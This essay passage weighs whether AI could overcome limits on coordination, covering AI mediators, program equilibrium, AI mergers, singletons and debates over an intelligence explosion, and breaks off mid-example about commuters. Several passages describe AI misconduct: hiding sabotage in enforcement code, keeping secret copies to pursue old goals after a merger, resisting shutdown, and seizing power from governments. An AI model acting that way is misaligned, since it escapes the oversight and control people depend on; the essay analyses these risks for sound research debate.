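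AI mediators might let parties look for a deal without revealing their secrets. *The Choice Transition*, an essay about what steers history, suggests that each side could brief a temporary AI negotiator. The negotiators would share what they had been told and work out terms, and their owners would then delete them. A single mediator could also work, running on hardware that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. For example, two AI companies could each tell it how long they would pause their research and on what conditions. If it found no deal that suited both, neither would learn why.

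Secrecy makes it safer to be honest with a mediator, but it doesn't remove the temptation to exaggerate. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $60 for something, a buyer would pay up to $100, and the mediator sets the price halfway between the figures they give. If both are honest, the price is $80. If the seller claims to need $90 and the buyer is honest, the price rises to $95. But if the buyer also exaggerates and claims a limit of $70, the mediator finds no deal, although both would have gained from one.

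The usual proposal for commitment problems is to make enforcement independent of the parties. Assadi describes a scheme in which countries that sign an environmental treaty first deposit a large sum, which they lose if they break the treaty. Each farmer on the lake could deposit $3,000 with a computer program that pays the money to the others if a sensor detects that the farmer's filter is off. Cheating would then be profitable only if the sensor took more than ten months to detect it. States have no court above them to hold their deposits, but cryptographic services that can hold deposits already exist. Assadi says that their main users at present are criminals, who use them, for example, to collect ransoms.

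Assadi also discusses "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement, but each rival would have a reason to sabotage them. A programming competition in 2015 tested how hard such sabotage would be to spot. Contestants had to write software for nuclear inspectors that would look honest to expert judges but would let a country pass off fake warheads as real ones and get credit for dismantling them. The winning program changed how many bytes of the measurement it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material passed as a warhead. A programming language that lets people prove what their code does might have exposed the trick, but the parties could still misunderstand what they had proved.

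### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how software could solve a commitment problem in principle. He considers two people who must each decide whether to let the public use their disk space. Each would rather keep their own space private, but both do better if they share than if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the payoffs might look like this:

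| | The other shares | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| You share | 3 | 0 |
| You refuse | 4 | 1 |

If they choose directly and only once, both refuse, because refusing earns each of them 1 more whatever the other does. In Tennenholtz's version, each instead hands in a program to choose for them. A computer runs both programs, and each program can read the other's text before it decides.

Suppose both people hand in the same program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, share. Otherwise, refuse." The texts match, so both programs share and each person gets 3. If one person hands in a different program to try to get 4, the texts no longer match, so the original program refuses and that person gets at most 1. Neither person can gain by changing programs if the other doesn't, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

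The trick works because each program's text is a commitment that the other program can check before acting, so neither side has to trust a promise. But the computer must run the programs that the two people handed in, and those programs must control what happens. In the lake example, a farmer's program might choose to filter while the farmer unplugs the filter.

Tennenholtz's program is also very fragile. If one person adds a single space to the text, the programs don't match and both refuse. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a less fragile program. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it shares without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and does whatever that program does. Two such programs would simulate each other for ever without the random element, which ends the chain after about 20 steps on average.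 They then both share, even if different people wrote them differently. Against a program that always refuses, Oesterheld's refuses 95 per cent of the time, so the refuser averages 1.15 and would have done much better by sharing.

Program equilibrium makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If both people hand in programs that always refuse, neither can gain by switching, so the old trap is still an equilibrium. Unfair deals can be equilibria too. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could produce by choosing their actions independently, at random if they like, provided that each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could limit that player to, which is 1 in the table above. The programs could settle on one person always sharing and the other sharing only 40 per cent of the time. The first would average 1.2 and the second 3.6, but the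 first would not gain by switching, because any other program would earn at most 1.

### Merging

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai (2019), a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, suggests that AIs could go further and merge by combining their utility functions, formulas that score every outcome by how much an AI wants it. They could do this by building a successor with a compromise between their goals and giving it everything they control.

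Suppose two AIs each own half of an island, and one wants as much forest as possible while the other wants as much farmland as possible. Under a treaty, both would have to guard the border and watch for cheating. If they instead build a successor that values forest and farmland equally, it can plant trees on all the hills and crops in all the valleys, where each grows best. The successor has no reason to break the deal, because it values both goals as the deal requires, and the original AIs have nothing left to fight with. But the two AIs must first agree on how much weight each goal gets, and each may exaggerate its strength to get more. Merging therefore deals with the commitment problem better than it deals with private information.

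Dai argues, in reply to the economist Robin Hanson, that AIs that can merge will not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Hanson had hoped that those same laws would protect people, who could then retire in comfort beside far more capable robots. Dai also expects that an AI that lets people shut it down could not merge with one that does not. If merging is a competitive advantage, developers who keep control of their systems will fall behind those who give it up.

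According to *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, Hanson finds it implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into one system. Merging also looks difficult for today's AI systems because they have no readable formula for their goals, only billions of numbers that developers set by training. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) compares AIs that read each other's code to people who try to build trust by looking at each other's brain scans. One AI could instead run a copy of another to see how it behaves, but the copy might act differently once it was free.

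Dai replied that AIs that improve themselves will probably end up with explicit goals, because these are harder for others to manipulate and less likely to drift. He added that AIs without explicit goals could still negotiate and build a successor together. The closest human equivalent is raising a child, and he expects building a successor to take far fewer resources and be much more reliable.

His first reply may be right in the long run, but it helps little while AIs are still hard to read, which is also when people would most need new agreements. The second is open to the original objection, because AIs that cannot read each other's goals would presumably struggle to read their successor's. Each would also have to worry that the other had hidden something in the design, as the winner of the programming competition did.

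Software may also be harder to punish than people. The police can find a person who breaks a contract, but an AI could keep a secret copy of itself on a distant server and pursue its old goals after the merger. Dai answers more generally that designers can try many more kinds of mind than evolution has, and that competition will favour those that cooperate well. That is a reason to expect AIs to get better at cooperating, but it does not explain how one AI would find another's hidden copies. A merger might still work if the things that matter most are factories and power plants, which are much harder to hide than software.

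### Who is in the deal

Even if AIs become very good at making deals with one another, as the optimists expect, people may not be able to join those deals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, argues that people could not take part in agreements between superintelligent AIs because they could not reliably work out what the AIs' code would do. A program equilibrium between two AIs doesn't help a person who can't read either program and whose mind the AIs can't read.

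AIs might not need to cooperate closely to push people aside. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made this point in reply to the 2023 post about brain scans. Spanish conquistadors conquered large parts of the Americas while fighting each other. If Kokotajlo is right, poor coordination among AIs would give people little protection.

Making agreement easier can harm people even when every AI does what its owner wants. If the two people in Tennenholtz's game are rival shopkeepers and "share" means keeping prices high, the program that got them out of the prisoner's dilemma now enforces a cartel at their customers' expense. The customers could form a bloc, as Krier's residents do against the factory, but they would have to know that the cartel existed, and having the money to shop elsewhere would help a great deal. A regulator might also find the cartel hard to prove if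 only the programs had communicated, and not the shopkeepers themselves.

### Steering the long run

*The Choice Transition* considers what would happen if people, or AIs, became good enough at reaching agreement to decide the course of history. According to the essay, blind forces have mostly determined that course so far: physics, then biological evolution, then the spread of ideas and practices that people copied without knowing why they worked. People today can plan a vaccination campaign or a Moon landing, but nobody in the 1870s chose a world with nuclear weapons and climate change for their great-great-grandchildren.

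The essay's "choice transition" is the point at which a person, an AI or a coalition gains control of the general direction. To do this, it would have to be powerful enough, see far enough ahead to shape new forces before they took over, care about the distant future, and coordinate well enough to act on its plans. Once in control, it could prevent anything that might replace it from arising, so the change might be permanent. The essay describes such a transition as very likely to happen eventually, but gives no probability.

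AI could help with foresight and coordination. It could explain a complicated plan to everyone who has to carry it out, or inspect a rival's laboratory without leaking its secrets. If AI also speeds up research, the transition might be over before most people notice it has begun. But according to the essay, AI could also make competition so intense that companies and governments can pursue only efficiency and growth. That would delay the transition and might prevent it.

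Whoever ends up in control may not have good aims. The essay's candidates include a democratic world republic, an immortal dictator, a single AI and a broad coalition of people with AI advisers. The hopeful case is that a broad coalition could form before any one party seizes control. The essay describes this as doubtful today but suggests that better AI tools could make it feasible in time. The same tools would be just as useful to a small group that wanted to shut everyone else out, so the outcome depends heavily on who gets them first and how widely they spread.

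One reader of the essay doubted that anyone could keep control permanently, because they would have to control every kind of competition forever, including competition among the ideas and people inside their own institutions. A society that still wants to learn has to try things out and keep what works, and the reader argued that this would always allow blind competition to return.

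## The view that one self-improving system could end the competition

Even when agreements are easier to reach, the parties can still lie to each other or break their word. Other writers expect AI to avoid this problem by leaving only one party with any real power.

This view starts with the statistician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, this machine could design a better one than people can, and its successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

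Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idea into a story about one particular system. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects his arguments with Robin Hanson, he describes a small team that adds a few deep insights of its own to published research. Working in a basement, the team builds an AI that is clever enough to rewrite its own code. Bostrom's idea of a singleton describes where such a story could end. Put together, the argument has five steps:

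1. People build an AI that designs AI better than they do. Research then escapes a physical limit, the human brain, which stays much the same however much its owner discovers.
2. The AI improves itself, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Progress no longer waits for people to have ideas or train their successors.
3. The gains stay inside one system. Rivals usually catch up by copying the leader, hiring its staff or buying its products, but this leader moves too fast for them.
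4. The lead becomes decisive, so the system can stop anyone else from catching up. It has escaped the restraint that rivals impose on one another, since no army or competitor can make it back down.
5. One power now chooses what many used to fight or bargain over. The obstacles to agreement no longer matter, because there is no deal to make.

Yudkowsky gives three reasons to expect an abrupt rise in AI ability, and he thinks any one of them could be enough. Computing power per dollar was doubling about every eighteen months with people doing the research, so it might double faster if computers did it. Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains and are only about four times as large, yet people are far more powerful, which suggests that small changes in design can bring large gains. And an AI, unlike a brain, could suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware.

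The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker than it looks, because people owe much of their power to language and to tools that millions of others improved over thousands of years. A person who grew up alone in a forest could not build a rocket. Small changes in the brain may have made this accumulation possible, but it took a whole species a very long time.

### Rescue or catastrophe

Alexander ends his essay by hoping for a King of the Lake on the largest scale, a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to stop competition from destroying them.

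Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes a singleton as a ruler that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and the allocation of land. It might do little more than keep the peace, while the people inside it pursue different goals much as they do in a democracy.

In his paper on human evolution, Bostrom argues that only a singleton could stop competition from eliminating traits that don't help their owners compete. Suppose one country taxes minds that do nothing but work, and subsidises minds that also make music and friends. It grows more slowly than countries without the tax, and they eventually overtake it. The policy stops selection among the country's own citizens, but selection among countries undoes the result. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can keep the tax without being overtaken.

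The word "only" depends on a broad definition of "singleton". Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, and even a moral code that enforces itself. Much of the strong coordination that Assadi lists as a separate safeguard would therefore also count as one. A strong advantage for defenders would not count, but it could also protect the country with the tax.

The same power would be a catastrophe if the system pursued the wrong goals. Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, but he wanted it to be docile enough to tell people how to control it. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had already written that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treats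 the explosion mainly as a danger to guard against. The *Singleton* entry in the LessWrong forum's reference pages notes that a singleton might destroy civilisation on coming to power.

Bostrom points out that a badly run state's neighbours may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people that life could be better. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, so its mistakes could last for ever. Alexander's hope and Yudkowsky's fear are compatible, because both expect a sufficiently powerful system to achieve its goals. The outcome then depends on whether its makers get those goals right beforehand.

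Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He relies partly on a historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. But the trend has sometimes reversed. After 1945, empires broke up into separate states, and the United Nations grew from 51 members to 193. Bostrom also says that cryptography might make some kinds of central control harder.

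### Where Hanson and Yudkowsky part

Hanson mainly disputes the claim that the gains would stay inside one system. In the debate, he imagines a company called UberTool, which secretly improves the tools it uses to improve its tools, until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asks what it would take to persuade an investor that this could work.

The closest real case Hanson knows of is that of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who argued in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a head start in self-improving tools, but it did not race ahead. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concludes that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and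 users.

Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's loop was too weak. The mouse may have made the engineers quicker at some jobs, but it didn't change their brains. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving its own ability to make further improvements.

Among the factors that help the best competitor pull away from the rest, Hanson also lists whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or on many small ones. Suppose each team has an even chance of finding each useful insight. If there are four to find, the average team finds two, and one team in sixteen finds all four, twice the average. If there are 400, the average team finds 200, and a team needs only about 215 to be in the top sixteenth, 8 per cent more than average. Leaks narrow the gap further by letting rivals copy the leader's insights.

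Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. If this feedback is fast enough, an 8 per cent lead might grow into a commanding one, though that also depends on how quickly further research gets harder.

In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person whether the first to reach an intelligence explosion would dominate more of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did. Hanson described three great accelerations in history. The first humans displaced nearly all their rivals. When farming spread, about half of the change came from farmers taking over land and half from locals copying them and intermarrying. Edinburgh was an early centre of the Industrial Revolution, but it needed trading partners, and others soon copied its methods. First movers gained less each time, which Hanson thinks was mainly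 because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky expects AI to resemble the arrival of human intelligence more than that of factories.

Three cases, one of which favours Yudkowsky, cannot settle the matter. Hanson gives the basement scenario a small probability and is glad that somebody is working on it.

### What has happened since

Events since then have fit Hanson's view on sharing better than Yudkowsky's. In 2011 Yudkowsky said that each AI project mostly wrote its own code, and he compared the projects to species, which exchange genes internally but not with each other. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design, and rival companies built their language models on it. Staff also move between these companies and take ideas with them. Several developers in the United States and China have repeatedly caught up with one another, and none has left the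 rest behind.

The basement scenario has also held up poorly. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites figures showing that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate it rises a thousandfold in four to five years. Developers have therefore had Yudkowsky's thousandfold increase in hardware more than once, but they paid for it gradually and in public view. Their models improved enormously, but none pulled far ahead of the others.

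Yudkowsky's argument about timing also looks weak. He thought an AI's explosive rise would probably take either less than a week or more than a century. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs 10¹⁵ steps in about six days and 10¹⁹ in about 160 years, and the range between those figures is a small part of a scale that runs from the briefest physical event to the age of the universe. He called this a naive version of the argument, and it works only for someone who knows nothing about how AI improves. Developers train large models for weeks or months and need years to build chip factories, so much of the work now falls within the range he considered unlikely.

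Yudkowsky's view of how intelligence works has held up better than Hanson's. Hanson spoke well of Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, but developers got much further by applying a few general learning methods to vast amounts of data. Yudkowsky was right that general methods could achieve a lot, although he expected deep insights to matter more and scale to matter less than they did.

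None of this tests his central claim directly, because people did most of the research during these years and his claim was about what would happen once they no longer did. Leaks might also slow down. A company that kept its best system for its own research would give rivals less to copy, and departing engineers would not take with them the insights that an AI found and used internally.

### Could one planner run a world?

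A system that won the competition would still have to decide what to do with everything it controlled, and economists have long doubted that a single mind could do this well. Hayek (1945) made this case in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, against economists who thought a planning board could set prices and production targets for a whole economy. He argued that the board could never have the knowledge it needed, because that knowledge is scattered among millions of people. One person knows which ships are about to sail half empty, and another knows of surplus stock that could cover a shortage. Much of this knowledge goes out of date quickly or is hard to put into words, so society can use it only if the people who have it make the decisions.

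His objection applies to a singleton that tries to run the economy itself. One that only kept the peace could leave markets alone, and the scattered knowledge would stay where it was useful.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether AI weakens the objection. They model a business with a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so whoever owns the ovens has more bargaining power when the parties divide the profits. Each party works harder when it expects to gain more from its work.

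They divide the profits by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. In half the orders, a manager joins before headquarters and has only his own assets to work with. In a sixth, he joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third, he joins last.

Let λ be the factor by which running both cafés together multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and let α be the fraction of the ordinary return that he could earn without headquarters. If headquarters owns the cafés, he gets λ/6 from the orders in which he joins it first and nothing from those in which he starts alone. If he owns his café, he gets 1/6 and α/2. The orders in which he joins last count equally either way. Central ownership gives him the stronger incentive if

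λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always works harder when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive overall. If a manager could earn 20 per cent of the return alone, running the cafés together must raise the return on his effort by more than 60 per cent.

Suppose, as Hayek did, that only the manager can hold the local knowledge, and that the ovens are useless without it. Headquarters can no longer run both cafés with only one manager's cooperation, so λ no longer affects the comparison. The manager still loses α/2 if headquarters owns his café. Local ownership is therefore better, however valuable coordination might have been.

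AI could restore the case for central control by turning what managers know into data. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers wanted peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn such things from its tills. AI could also help headquarters use what it learns. If there are *N* cafés and headquarters can keep track of only *K* of them, central ownership is sure to win when

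λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 20 per cent, the threshold falls steeply as headquarters becomes able to handle more of them:

| Cafés that headquarters can keep track of | λ above which central ownership is sure to win |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in American retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. These figures fit the model but mostly reflect older computers, and large chains also grew for other reasons, such as their power to bargain with suppliers.

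They also list reasons some decisions would stay local. AI may handle rare cases badly, people may insist on human judges, and signals take minutes to reach Mars. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

The model applies better to a company than to the world economy. Walmart plans inside a market, where it can use prices set elsewhere to judge what flour and lorries are worth, and can learn from rivals what it is doing wrong. A planner that owned everything would have to replace those prices and rivals as well as the shopkeeper's memory. The model also doesn't explain why a manager would hand over knowledge that protects his income. Codifying helps only with knowledge that already exists, and customers may not know what they want until somebody offers it to them.

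### People who react to the planner

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, raise a different problem, which better data alone would not solve. Developers usually train AI on records of the past and test it on tasks that do not react to it. The researchers call this approach "solipsistic" because it treats other people as a fixed part of the environment. Once the AI is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour in response, and the patterns it learned may no longer hold.

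They call optimisation "self-undermining" when changes that improve a system's score on old data make it perform worse in use. Suppose a tax office learns that cheats tend to file round numbers, and that last year every thousand audits of such returns recovered $10 million. As it audits more of them, cheats stop rounding. If every extra thousand audits lowers the amount recovered per thousand by $1 million, then the audits recover *a*(10 − *a*) million dollars in total, where *a* is the number of audits in thousands.

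| Audits | Recovery that old data predict | Actual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $20 million | $16 million |
| 5,000 | $50 million | $25 million |
| 8,000 | $80 million | $16 million |

Past 5,000 audits, the office recovers less the more it relies on the pattern, although its records promise the opposite.

One could reply that a cleverer system would foresee the reaction and stop at 5,000. Trivedi and colleagues answer that nobody has data on how people will respond to a system that has never existed, that people also react to being predicted, and that there are too many possible combined reactions to manage.

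A forecaster can allow for the effect of its own forecast, so the problem of people reacting to predictions is less serious than it sounds. Suppose that announcing a turnout of *f* per cent produces an actual turnout of 90 − *f*/2 per cent. A forecast of 80 would bring turnout down to 50, but a forecast of 60 would come true. The forecaster has to know how voters respond, though, and at first it may not. A system that kept learning after its release could find out by trial and error, but its errors might do great harm if it controlled everything.

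The mathematical result also holds only if people's reactions are strong and work against the system. Tax cheats meet both conditions, but drivers who adjust to a sensible new delivery timetable may make it work better. Several of the paper's examples, such as pricing programs that learn to keep prices high, involve many systems reacting to each other. A singleton could end some of those contests, but the people living under it would still react to it.

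Trivedi and colleagues have a second argument, which would hold even if prediction were perfect. People must be able to challenge important decisions, and they may resist or withdraw from arrangements they consider illegitimate. Like Bostrom, they also warn that a single optimiser with slightly wrong goals would have no competitor to expose the mistake. These are strong reasons to doubt that a lone system would rule well, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could rule at all. A powerful enough planner could make people easier to predict by leaving them fewer choices, which would destroy some of what Alexander hoped it would protect.

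## The view that the claim rests on speculative assumptions

Before a planner can rule the world, somebody has to build it. Sceptics think that the stories about runaway competition, effortless bargaining and a lone ruler all rely on things that nobody has shown about AI. The full claim, that AI could escape the limits on coordination problems and then keep improving in a self-feeding cycle, needs at least four assumptions:

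- Research ability keeps compounding, so each generation of AI improves the next by at least as much as the last one did.
- Nothing else becomes the bottleneck, such as computing power, slow experiments or human approval.
- An AI that is good at research can turn that ability into power over governments, companies and armies.
- The limits come from human weaknesses such as ignorance and slowness, and not from the structure of the situation, which would trap cleverer parties too.

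Someone who gave each of the four assumptions a 70 per cent chance, provided the earlier ones held, would give all four together only a 24 per cent chance. But weaker versions of the claim need fewer assumptions. For example, the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear does not depend on runaway growth.

### Why growth might not last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes the first assumption. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times greater than human intelligence. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years if intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. In a model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the same increase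 takes less than 18 months.

Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because growth that looks explosive often levels off. World population once grew so fast that a model published in 1960 predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

Good ideas also become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same difficulty, because the easiest discoveries run out no matter who looks for them.

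However, a company can copy AI systems that do research. If a round of progress makes each one half as productive but lets the company run four times as many, research still goes twice as fast. Diminishing returns slow the loop but do not necessarily stop it, and only measurement can show which effect is stronger. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong.

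Thorstad also cites physical constraints. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing in more of them risks overheating, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Developers can get around these limits for a while by buying more chips instead of waiting for better ones, but they need ever more money and electricity to do so.

Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains.

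This last argument depends on the units used to measure progress. Every extra 400 points on the chess rating scale multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a program that gains 400 points a decade improves linearly by rating but exponentially by odds. Thorstad reasonably asks believers to explain what they mean by a thousandfold increase in intelligence, but he also needs a scale to support his claim that intelligence grows slowly.

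### Two arguments for an explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, an AI 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker could build a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. He cited the computing pioneer Alan Turing as evidence. Chalmers thought the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but that it was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would design nothing important.

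Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that the proportion would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. Chalmers also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers.

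According to Bostrom, the speed of an AI's progress equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of the next improvement, which he calls "recalcitrance". He suggests that the difficulty might stay low because developers could streamline the first uploaded brain, train an AI on a bigger library or buy better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to think that the gains would continue for long enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might be enough, or that an AI might become good enough at general reasoning to take over its own improvement. Thorstad thinks that these suggestions merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

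The most dramatic growth in Bostrom's model comes from assuming that progress gets easier. Suppose an AI with twice the intelligence puts in twice the effort. If the next improvement is as hard as the last, progress goes twice as fast. Bostrom assumes it is only half as hard, so progress goes four times as fast. He bases this on the history of computing, supposing that capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the eighteenfold fall in chipmakers' productivity shows the effort was far from constant. If the next improvement were twice as hard, the AI's extra effort would only keep progress at the same speed.

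These criticisms seriously weaken both arguments, but better evidence may have appeared since. For instance, Thorstad doubted that training an AI on the whole Library of Congress would suddenly produce superintelligence. He was right that it would not be sudden, but developers did train AI on vast amounts of text. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) notes that today's systems can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, although they still can't edit his videos.

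### Can a program improve itself?

In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy looks for limits that no amount of effort could remove. Physics limits how much any computer can calculate. Some problems have no solution that a computer could find, and others leave no room for improvement. Computers have solved checkers, for example, so a more intelligent player could not do better. These limits show that improvement must stop somewhere, but not that it would stop near the human level. Yampolskiy says that the limits on available matter are obviously far away.

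He also doubts that a program could check its successors. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a certain way, such as intelligently. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent mathematical system, if it is powerful enough, cannot prove that everything it proves is true. These results would make it hard for an AI to be mathematically certain about a successor. But developers work without that certainty. They test a new model on thousands of tasks, and they design it for a purpose instead of picking it at random from all possible programs.

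Tests can miss errors, though, and Yampolskiy worries that small ones could build up like mutations. If each new version had a 1 per cent chance of introducing an unnoticed fault, the chance of at least one such fault after a hundred versions would be 63 per cent. This is a better objection than the theorems, because a fault in the tests themselves could hide later faults.

A system might also become too complex to understand itself. Yampolskiy calls this the "Munchausen obstacle", after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. However, people have been improving neural networks for years without fully understanding how they work.

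Yampolskiy offers a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible, but the same reasoning would rule out education. The proof starts with a program that cannot solve a problem. If the program could rewrite itself into one that can, the rewriting would count as part of the solution, so the original program could have solved the problem after all. By this reasoning, a student who cannot speak Japanese but learns it in a course could speak it all along.

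He then suggests that if intelligence has a maximum, self-improving systems would all converge on the same design and basic goals, and so form a singleton. The last step does not follow, because two identical systems that each want resources for themselves have good reason to fight over them.

### Losses in the loop

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI already helps to build better AI. But he expects friction to use up so much of the gain that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. A runaway loop would require AI to improve itself without outside help, gain more with each round and lose no efficiency.

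His first doubt is about how much research AI can automate. AI agents are good at improving a single score, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. But a model with a better score may not be more useful, and the best researchers have to make many ideas work together without making anything else worse.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher might get a lot out of directing three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Similar agents also tend to have similar ideas, and if 10,000 agents all draw on the same ten, most of them add very little. Thorstad's remaining reason for doubting an explosion is a related point about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a job became a thousand times faster and the rest did not speed up, the whole job would be only 9.9 times faster.

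Lambert's third source of friction is office politics. Executives decide who gets computing power, and they are unlikely to let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of it as they like. That is true today, but executives could decide otherwise if they feared losing to a rival that had already given its AI systems that freedom.

In reply to the charge of narrowness, Patel argues that progress in AI research has many measurable signs, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, and that advances tend to spread. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, but it also turned out to be good at generating images. One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is defining a measure that an AI can't game, and finding data to match. Patel answered by citing a study he had helped to fund, which found that better data explained more of the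 progress in the first stage of training since 2019 than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering it and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without being experts in anything else.

This makes it more plausible that AI could automate a large part of the work, but not that it could automate all of it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with better models, because they take recursive self-improvement seriously and want early warning of it. Lambert goes further and predicts that human intuition will remain the final bottleneck, which assumes that AI will not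 acquire the same intuition.

### From research to power

Even an AI that was brilliant at research would have to turn its discoveries into power. According to Thorstad, Bostrom could cover this step of the argument quickly because, in his scenario, superintelligence arrived with "cognitive superpowers" before anyone could react. If progress is slower, rivals have time to compete and people have time to prepare. Other writers have replaced the superpowers with more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money and persuading people. Thorstad says they still have to show how these abilities could cause human extinction or something equally permanent. Even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall short of that.

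An AI could take power without causing extinction. Small groups of officers have seized countries without destroying them, and a singleton only has to keep rivals from challenging it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one in three chance that AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. That is one expert's judgement, and others would give a much lower figure.

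Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI will transform society, but they expect people and organisations to determine how fast. An AI might discover a drug in a week, but clinical trials would still take years. Similarly, it might draft a fishing treaty in an afternoon, but governments would still have to ratify it and train inspectors. Kapoor and colleagues also want to know whether computer simulations could replace some trials, and how regulators could work faster without becoming careless.

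They assume that institutions can delay the use of AI. A drug regulator can, because selling an unapproved drug is illegal. But attackers don't seek approval before launching a cyberattack, and a company may fall behind its competitors if it waits for its staff to adjust. Human delay therefore protects people best where someone has the authority to enforce it.

### Better drivers, the same traffic

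Some critics think the whole discussion is mistaken about what prevents coordination. They argue that people already know how to reduce traffic and build more housing but can't agree on who should make the sacrifices.

Suppose 1,000 commuters can take either of two roads into town. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short one takes 0.06 minutes for every car on it, so it also takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it. Each driver prefers the short road as long as anyone else is on the long one, so they all end up on it and spend an hour getting to work. If 500 took the long road instead, the other 500 would arrive in 30 minutes and the average would fall to 45.

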